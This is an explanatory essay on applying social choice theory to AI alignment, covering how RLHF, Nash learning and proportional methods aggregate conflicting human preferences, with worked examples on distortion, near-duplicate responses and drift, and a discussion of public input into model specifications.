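Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the dataset contains four versions of b, and people are evenly split between any two of them. Response a still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each version of b wins 40% against a, 100% against c and 50% against the other three versions, which gives a score of (0.4 + 1 + 1.5)/5 = 0.58. Response a now comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Extra versions of c raise b's score instead, because b beats every one of them.

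In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang require that adding a near-copy of a response barely changes the existing rewards, and that the copy and the original have almost the same reward. They prove that standard RLHF violates this condition.

Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both its responses. If a, b and c would otherwise have equal weights, the four versions of b split b's third of the total weight, and b comes first again. The proof also requires a small penalty on large rewards and assumes that people's preferences change gradually between similar responses.

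The drawback is that someone has to decide which responses are similar. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" are close by most measures of text similarity, but nobody should treat them as duplicates.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If the reward model can give each response any reward, RLHF satisfies the weak Pareto condition. When everyone prefers response y to response z, anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that response, so y has the higher Borda score.

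A practical reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it has to calculate rewards from features that responses share. This can break the guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy explain the problem in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), using an example that Luise Ge and others published in 2024. Here is a version with length and politeness as the features. Sixty per cent of people like both equally, and 40% care only about brevity.

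| Response | Length | Politeness | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| c′ | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 | −0.99 |

Suppose the reward is v × length + w × politeness. Among a, b and c, the 60% prefer the longer response in every pair and the 40% prefer the shorter one. By symmetry, the best fit puts b's reward halfway between the other two. The reward for a exceeds b's by v, and b's exceeds c's by v + w, so these gaps are equal only if w is zero. The reward then increases with length and does not depend on politeness.

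We now add a near-copy of each response, calling the copy of c c′. The copies hardly change the fit, because each has almost the same reward as its original for any v and w. Everyone prefers c′ to c, but c′ has a lower reward because it is slightly shorter.

This happens because v and w have to fit all the comparisons at once, and pairs with large differences affect the fit most. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can fail too. For polynomials of degree d, their counterexample needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

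These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often such failures occur in practice, and unanimity is rare among thousands of annotators. But Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with developers who ask which response better follows each of a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If we treat the principles as voters, unanimity is common, and a response worse on every principle could still have the higher reward.

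They also show that, for linear rewards and under some further assumptions, the Pareto condition holds if the compared responses are chosen to differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Even then, the reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison shows which response someone prefers, but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this missing information matters. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Someone whose utility is x higher for response a than for response b chooses a with probability σ(βx), so people make fewer mistakes when β is higher or the difference in utility is larger.

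Let β = 5, and suppose 10% of people prefer a by 1 while 90% prefer b by 0.1.

| Group | Gain from a | Chance of choosing a | Contribution to average gain | Contribution to a's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 99.3% | 0.10 | 9.9% |
| 90% | −0.1 | 37.8% | −0.09 | 34.0% |
| Everyone | | | 0.01 | 43.9% |

Average utility is higher with a, but a wins only 44% of comparisons. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but their chance of choosing a is only four times as far from 50%. Asking more people doesn't help, because a would also win 44% of comparisons if everyone preferred b by 0.049.

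Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe the effect in terms of weights in *The Sign Estimator*. If utilities are linear and the differences between responses are normally distributed, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their answers. Someone who would nearly always give the same answer if a comparison were repeated has a variance close to zero, so the people with the strongest preferences count least. For example, suppose 70% of people gain 1 from a response and 30% lose M, and they choose it with probabilities σ(1) and σ(−M). The response then wins more than 51% of comparisons however large M is.

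Aouad and colleagues propose to count only whether the reward model ranks each pair as the annotator did, so the model follows the majority. They prove that this gives the same ranking as average utility if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, because the median and the mean are then equal. This resembles Pivato's argument for majority rule. In the example with β = 5, preferences are not symmetric, and this method also chooses b.

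They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers. The learned reward disagreed with average utility on 8% of pairs, down from about 12% under standard RLHF. Symmetry did not hold exactly in this test, which suggests that the method can tolerate some violations. However, simulated people may disagree less than real users, or in different ways.

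### How one comparison can reveal the average

Ge and colleagues proved that one comparison per person is enough to find average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is not enough for any method. The two results rely on different assumptions:

| | Ge and colleagues | Gölz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Weighted sums of known features | Any numbers from 0 to 1 |
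| Stakes | Everyone's arrow has length 1 | Can differ from person to person |
| Questions | Every direction is available | Pairs from a fixed list |

In the town where people want to move the budget north, for parks, or east, for libraries, suppose that choosing a instead of b moves the budget one unit north. The 10% who gain 1 want to go due north. The 90% who lose 0.1 also have arrows of length 1, so they must care strongly about something else. Suppose they want to go about 6 degrees south of due east.

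If we ask about a direction slightly more than 6 degrees east of north, these people say yes, so we can tell from their answers to other questions that they only barely oppose going north. If they had wanted to go due south, they would have kept saying no until we asked about a direction 90 degrees from north.

If we drop the assumption about length, the 90% might want to go due south but care very little about the budget in any direction. Ge and colleagues' method would still give them arrows of length 1 and recommend b.

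People's answers cannot show whether the lengths are equal (see the previous section). Assuming they are equal may still be a fair way to treat people, since it stops anyone from gaining influence by caring more. Ordinary RLHF data also fall short of the other requirement, because nobody ensures that the pairs cover every direction.

### The unavoidable loss

Gölz and colleagues measure how far a method can fall short by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility. They let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the ratio reflects information the comparisons lack rather than small samples.

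They prove that with one comparison per person and a long list of responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

The proof uses an example with one good response among many mediocre ones. With β = 5, suppose 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for a special response and 0 for the rest. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so comparisons between any two responses split almost exactly 50–50, and a small adjustment makes the split exact. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times the average of about 0.01 for each of the others, but the comparison data can't distinguish it from them. Any method therefore has to guess which response is best, and on a long list it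 will almost always guess wrong.

The bound falls towards 1 as β falls towards zero, so mistakes by annotators help. When people choose almost at random, their chance of picking a response rises nearly in proportion to how much they gain from it, so the share of people picking each response reveals average utility. If they never made mistakes, a slight preference and a strong one would produce the same answer. However, noisier answers are needed in larger numbers.

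If each person makes two or more comparisons, a method could in principle detect the minority by finding answers that tend to come from the same people. The bound still applies to methods, including RLHF, that give little or no probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

Without a limit on drift, RLHF puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable one:

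| β | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 |

For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about β, twice the unavoidable loss. The upper bound grows like β²/4, and it is not known where between these two bounds the worst case lies. These results also apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

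### The dispute over drift

The results for RLHF become much worse when the trained model must stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, shown here for β = 10:

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999 people in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 person in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly everyone wants c, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the limit on drift prevents training from making it common. The starting model produces a and b equally often, and training can shift almost all of the probability to either. Training should favor a, which has an average utility of 0.1, over b, which has 0.0002.

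Suppose, however, that c appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as a or b. The Borda scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Response a wins 0.022% of its comparisons with c, mostly by mistake. Response b wins 0.025%, because the one person in 5,000 nearly always chooses it. So b has the higher reward, and RLHF produces an average utility 500 times lower than it could. In examples like this, the distortion grows exponentially with β.

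There is no upper bound if certain responses are paired unusually often. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for LM Arena, which ranks language models with the same Bradley–Terry fit and shows visitors new and highly ranked models more often than others.

The example relies on an extreme mismatch, since c dominates the comparisons but the starting model hardly ever produces it. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two distributions match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range.

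The number B describes the mismatch. It is an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio between how common a response is in the comparisons and how common it is in the starting model's output. If some response is a thousand times as common in the comparisons, B must be at least 6.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and for a representative range of penalties on drift, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible rate.

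The two papers are consistent. RLHF can fail exponentially, but the failure comes from the choice of data and is not inherent in fitting a single reward. A developer can largely avoid it by clipping rewards and asking annotators to compare responses sampled from the starting model. The risk returns if the developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes a model trained by RLHF with matching distributions as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. This is too strong if "best possible" means the model one would choose knowing everyone's utilities, because the loss of about β/2 is unavoidable in the worst case.

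The dispute also matters less where developers do not limit drift in this way. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty. But those models learn from automatic checks of their answers rather than from a reward model.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One alternative is to skip the rewards and use the majority preferences directly. When these form a Condorcet cycle, there is no natural winner, so Germain Kreweras and later Peter Fishburn proposed the maximal lotteries mentioned earlier. A maximal lottery is a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. If we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, a random person is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second.

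Suppose 40% of people rank three responses abc, 35% bca and 25% cab. Then 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a, so the margins are 30, 50 and 20 percentage points. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery chooses each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 0.5 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.3 for c. Since c beats a by 20 points and b loses to a by 30, the lottery's expected margin against a is 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 0. Its expected margins against b and c are also zero.

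If one response beats every other one, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the example with rankings abc and bca, it chooses a, whereas RLHF favours b.

The lottery is also the solution of a game in which two players each name a response and the winner's payoff is the majority margin. Rémi Munos and others applied this idea to whole language models in Nash learning from human feedback. A model trains against versions of itself until no other permitted model produces responses that people prefer to its own more than half the time. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

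Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion. They first show that if average utility is U for one response and V for another, the share of people who choose the first exceeds one half by at most

βU/4 − (σ(β) − 1/2)V.

With β = 5, this is 1.25U − 0.493V. Suppose the first response is drawn from the maximal lottery, so that U is the lottery's average utility, and the second is the response with the highest average utility. The lottery at least ties with the second response, so 1.25U − 0.493V cannot be negative. V is therefore at most 2.53 times U, which matches the unavoidable distortion.

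The argument for RLHF has an extra step. A high Borda score guarantees only that a response does well against an average rival, so one has to compare the winner with the average rival and then the average rival with the best response. Each comparison can lose a factor of 2.53, which is why the upper bound contains a square.

The argument for the maximal lottery works for any set of permitted rivals. A limit on drift therefore does not raise the distortion when distortion is measured against the best permitted model. Which pairs the annotators see most often also does not matter, as long as they see every pair sometimes.

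Nash learning is best in the worst case, but RLHF does better for some populations. Suppose that in the example with rankings abc and bca, people make almost no mistakes, the 60% only slightly prefer a to b, and the 40% strongly dislike a. Then b has the higher average utility, so RLHF makes the better choice by choosing b. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that an equilibrium against an adversarial opponent is a pessimistic goal that may not suit training generative models. Nash learning does not recover hidden intensity either. When 10% strongly prefer a and 90% slightly prefer b, both methods choose b.

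Near-duplicates also remain a problem. Adding an exact copy of an option does not affect the rest of a maximal lottery, because the copy and the original split the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues report that an approximate copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original.

### Guarantees for groups

Some groups can do badly even when distortion is low for the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning so that its distortion guarantee holds for every group on a list. They rely on the fact that a service with user accounts has some information about its users and can give different people different responses.

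If two equally large groups have different favourite responses, and each group assigns a utility of 1 to its favourite and 0 to every other response, then using the same lottery between the two favourites for everyone gives an average utility of 0.5, whatever the odds. Giving each group its own favourite raises the average to 1.

If groups did not overlap, one could run Nash learning once for each. But people belong to many groups at once, such as an age group, a profession and a country. Twenty overlapping groups could form about a million combinations, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), instead keeps a lottery for each group. When a new person arrives, it combines the lotteries of that person's groups, then updates them after the person makes one comparison.

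With enough comparisons, the distortion for every group at once is provably at most the unavoidable value, 2.53 for β = 5. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single lottery for that group. A group with 1% of the population requires ten times as many comparisons as one with 10%, because fewer of the people sampled belong to it. Adding groups requires few extra comparisons, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

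No method can improve on this value for groups whose members have nothing relevant in common. For like-minded groups, Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee. Suppose a group's average utility would be 0.80 if each member had their personal favourite, and 0.78 under the best single lottery for the group. With β = 5 and enough comparisons, GLHF falls short of that lottery by at most 1.53 times the difference, or about 0.03, so the group gets at least 0.75, compared with 0.31 under the general guarantee alone.

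In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person and used separate ratings to measure utility. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible responses, so this is only weak evidence about how GLHF would work in a large AI service. GLHF also requires the developer to list the groups in advance and know which of them each user belongs to. A group that is not on the list has no guarantee of its own.

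## Whose preferences an AI system should count, and with what weight

GLHF works only after the developer has listed the groups, and the other methods leave choices to the developer too. Someone has to decide who belongs to the population, how much weight each person gets, and whether the model should follow average utility, the majority, or each group in proportion to its size. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such choices are already implicit in many machine-learning systems, without anyone asking whether they are right.

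### Who belongs to the population

By default, developers count the preferences of the people they hire. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that researchers have mostly recruited annotators through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues start instead from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect, and treat the annotators as a sample of them. Developers could select this sample the way governments select citizens' assemblies, or let stakeholders elect representatives.

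Stakeholders include people who never use the system, such as job applicants screened by an employer's AI. Small children and animals can't easily report their preferences, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest that others might speak for them.

If there will be 10¹⁷ future people, as in Tarsney and Thomas's example, weighting everyone equally would leave the 10¹⁰ people alive today with about a ten-millionth of the total. But nobody can ask future people what they want, so their weight would in effect go to whoever guesses their preferences. The alternative is to survey only living people, which protects future generations only as far as living people care about them.

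### How much each person counts

Zhou's theorem allows the planner's weights λ to differ from the actual population μ, and developers can create the same mismatch by accident. If they pool all comparisons, someone who makes a hundred counts as much as a hundred people who make one each.

Unequal weights can also be deliberate. Conitzer and colleagues consider giving more weight to experienced evaluators, which violates anonymity, and leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI. Whether they should plausibly depends on what is being decided. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and people's errors are independent, the most accurate rule gives someone who is right with probability p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). One person who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. This supports giving doctors more weight on drug doses, but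 not on how blunt a chatbot should be.

### A 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of people prefer response a and 30% prefer response b.

| What the model follows | How often it gives a |
|---|---|
| The majority | 100% |
| Each group in proportion | 70% |
| Average utility, if everyone cares equally | 100% |
| Average utility, if the 30% care three times as much | 0% |

RLHF can produce the result in either of the first two rows, depending on the penalty λ on drift from the starting model. The fitted rewards for the two responses differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting model produces both responses equally often, the trained model produces response *a* 70% of the time when λ is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when λ is 0.1. An engineer who adjusts this penalty therefore also chooses between proportionality and majority rule, perhaps without knowing it.

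If 70% of users prefer one response, 30% prefer another, and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, proportional answers give 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of users the response they prefer, compared with 70% under majority rule. The strongest case for proportionality is on controversial questions, where majority rule would remove a view held by 30% of people from a system that millions consult. Even there, selecting several representative answers and presenting them together, an option Conitzer and colleagues describe, seems better than alternating between answers.

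If the model has data on what each user wants, it can give everyone their preferred response. That works for tone and length, but not for decisions that affect several people at once, such as who should receive a kidney.

### Proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favourite response. If there are only two responses, comparing them shows how large each group is. If there are more, a comparison between two of them doesn't reveal anyone's favourite, but it does limit how large the groups can be. For example, if only 40% of people prefer b to a, then b can be the favourite of at most 40%, because everyone whose favourite is b also prefers it to a. The upper bound for each response is therefore its lowest vote share against any other response. Their method, population-proportional alignment, gives each response a probability proportional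 to this bound.

In the earlier example where 60% of people rank three responses abc and 40% rank them bca, the bounds are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for c. They add up to 1, so the model gives response a 60% of the time and response b 40% of the time, in proportion to the size of each group. RLHF without a limit on drift would always choose b, and a maximal lottery would always choose a.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies monotonicity and the weak Pareto condition, both applied to probabilities, and two new axioms:

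- Proportional alignment: each group's favourite gets at least some positive fraction of the probability that the group's size would justify.
- Bounded manipulation: a group's size limits what it can achieve by misreporting. Under their method, a group with a share w of the population can't push its favourite above (1 + w)/2, which is 65% for a group of 30%.

Random dictatorship also satisfies all four and is perfectly proportional, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply it. Suppose half the population ranks three responses abc and the other half ranks them cba. The population splits 50–50 on every pair, and b is nobody's favourite. The splits are the same if the rankings are bac and cab, but b is then the favourite of half the population.

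The same example limits every method that uses only comparisons. If all pairs among n responses are tied, any one response could be the favourite of half the population. The method must give at least one response a probability of 1/n or less, and that response could be the favourite. So no such method can guarantee every group more than 2/n of its proportional share, which is 2% with a hundred responses. Asking people for their favourite would solve the problem, but only where the list is short enough to read.

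Proportional alignment is also incompatible with always choosing the Condorcet winner. In the 70/30 case, that rule would give response a all the probability and the 30% nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply each response's probability by e^(su), where u is the response's bound and s is an adjustable setting, and then rescale. Response a gets 70% at s = 0 and about 95% at s = 5, and the model approaches majority rule as s grows.

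One test of the proportional model used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. The model's choice beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF. But its worst-treated group got 49% of its proportional share, while under both RLHF and Nash learning at least one group got nothing. In another test, where a small language model answered questions about favourite colours, the worst-treated group got only 9% of its share.

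Near-duplicate answers are a serious weakness of this method. If the 30% who like b are evenly split between two versions of it, each version still has a bound of 0.3, because each gets 30% against a. The bounds are then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, so the two versions together get 46% of the probability. Four versions would get 63%, so a method meant to give each group a fair share would give a minority more probability than the majority because its favourite answer has several wordings.

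### How far a group moves the result

The weight a developer gives a group can differ greatly from the group's influence on the trained model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for calculating both that influence and how much it disadvantages others. The framework assumes, as Ge and colleagues do, that utility is a weighted sum of features. A model's impact is its average effect on each feature, compared with choosing between responses at random. A person's gain from the model is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the value the person places on that feature.

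Suppose half of an assistant's choices are between a shorter and a longer answer, and half are between a more and a less cautious one. The 70% gain 1 from a shorter answer and lose 0.5 from a more cautious one. The 30% lose 0.5 from a shorter answer and gain 2 from a more cautious one.

| Rule | Answers | Gain for each of the 70% | Gain for each of the 30% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Shorter, more cautious | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
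| Majority vote on each choice | Shorter, less cautious | 0.375 | −0.625 | 0.075 |
| Random dictatorship | As in the row above, but only 70% of the time | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.03 |

We can find the minority's influence under the first rule by leaving them out. The model then does what the majority wants, as in the second row. Including the minority therefore gives each of its members 1 unit more and everyone else 0.25 units less.

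The same model maximises average utility for any weight on the minority between 20% and 67%, so the minority's influence is not proportional to its weight. Cutting the weight from 30% to 21% leaves the model unchanged, but cutting it to 19% reverses every choice about caution.

The first rule also rewards exaggeration. If the 70% claimed to lose 2 from caution instead of 0.5, the model would stop being cautious. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting under the other two rules. They also show that a single model can have the same expected impact as random dictatorship, so a developer need not draw a dictator at random. RLHF produces such a model if people make no mistakes and each person's share of the comparisons is the same for every question. In the example, however, both of the rules that prevent manipulation leave the minority worse off than random answers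 would.

In their film experiment, Kim and colleagues measured influence differently, as how much a group could raise the probability of its favourite film by misreporting its preferences. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under their own method with s = 1.

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public about the rules a model should follow, as well as about individual responses. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the rules with broad support across opinion groups into a list of principles and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the principles overlapped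 with Anthropic's own. Anthropic added only one principle from the list, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Interpreting the 80% also requires knowing how often participants agreed with each other.

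A random sample of a thousand people is enough to estimate a share of the population to within about 3 percentage points, so recruitment matters more than sample size. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If 80% of the US participants preferred a response that only 40% of the others preferred, 53% of the sample would prefer it, but weighting the two groups by their shares of the world's population would lower that to 42%. Weighting can't represent the views of people who don't read English, because none of them took part.

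Participants influenced the text of the Spec rather than the model directly. Researchers and a reasoning model turned disagreements into proposed changes, concentrating on views that participants shared. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. This process is closer to consultation than to voting, and it avoids the hardest part of aggregation by setting aside questions that divided participants.

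### What the company decides

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. An open invitation like this has no sampling frame, so the replies come from whoever feels strongly enough to write.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and developers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) adds that instructions at the highest level can come only from the Spec itself, and that OpenAI left its "red lines" unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment not to let anyone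 use the company's models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes.

Below that level, most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so public preferences matter mainly for setting the defaults. The 70/30 case doesn't require a vote if a and b differ only in style, because each user can have the one they prefer. It also doesn't require one if a and b are opposing political opinions, because the model by default approaches the question objectively and takes a side only if someone asks it to.

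OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping some decisions to itself. Participants in the 2025 exercise judged one prompt at a time, and OpenAI points out that such judgements may not account for wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. But this is equally a reason to ask the public better questions. A citizens' assembly, for example, could hear evidence about manipulation before voting.

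### Should an AI system aggregate preferences at all?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide how developers handle disagreement. One can object that the theory doesn't say which rule to use. In their own example, 23 people rank three options:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 4 | ACB |
| 9 | BCA |
| 4 | CAB |
| 2 | CBA |

The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, chooses B. Whoever chooses the rule therefore determines the winner. The best reply from advocates of social choice theory is that a developer who ignores the theory still uses a rule, because fitting one reward model to conflicting answers also aggregates them. Few people can inspect that aggregation, whereas critics can at least examine and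 dispute an explicit rule.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor guide to what people value, and that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would agree on. A student may prefer a tutor who supplies the answers, for example, but a tutor's role is to help the student learn. However, people disagree about standards too, so someone still has to aggregate their views on those. Defenders can answer that people with opposed preferences can agree on the same standard for different reasons, without anyone aggregating their views, as patients of every political party expect a doctor to keep their secrets. This answer is convincing for well-established roles, but less so for a general-purpose assistant, whose role people are still arguing about.

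Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wish to be. Future people and animals would count to the extent that we would care about them under those conditions. But nobody could check the AI's prediction of these idealised wishes, and the wishes might still conflict. To deal with conflict, Yudkowsky would have the AI act only where the wishes largely agree. Like a supermajority rule, this protects people from having others' plans imposed on them but can leave a bad status quo in place.

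It does not solve the first problem, which the 2026 Model Spec addresses for ordinary assistants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. Under the Spec, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that his proposal was for an AI that shapes the whole future and cannot consult everyone it affects. Such an AI would have to do some guessing, but its wrong guesses would also be much harder to correct.
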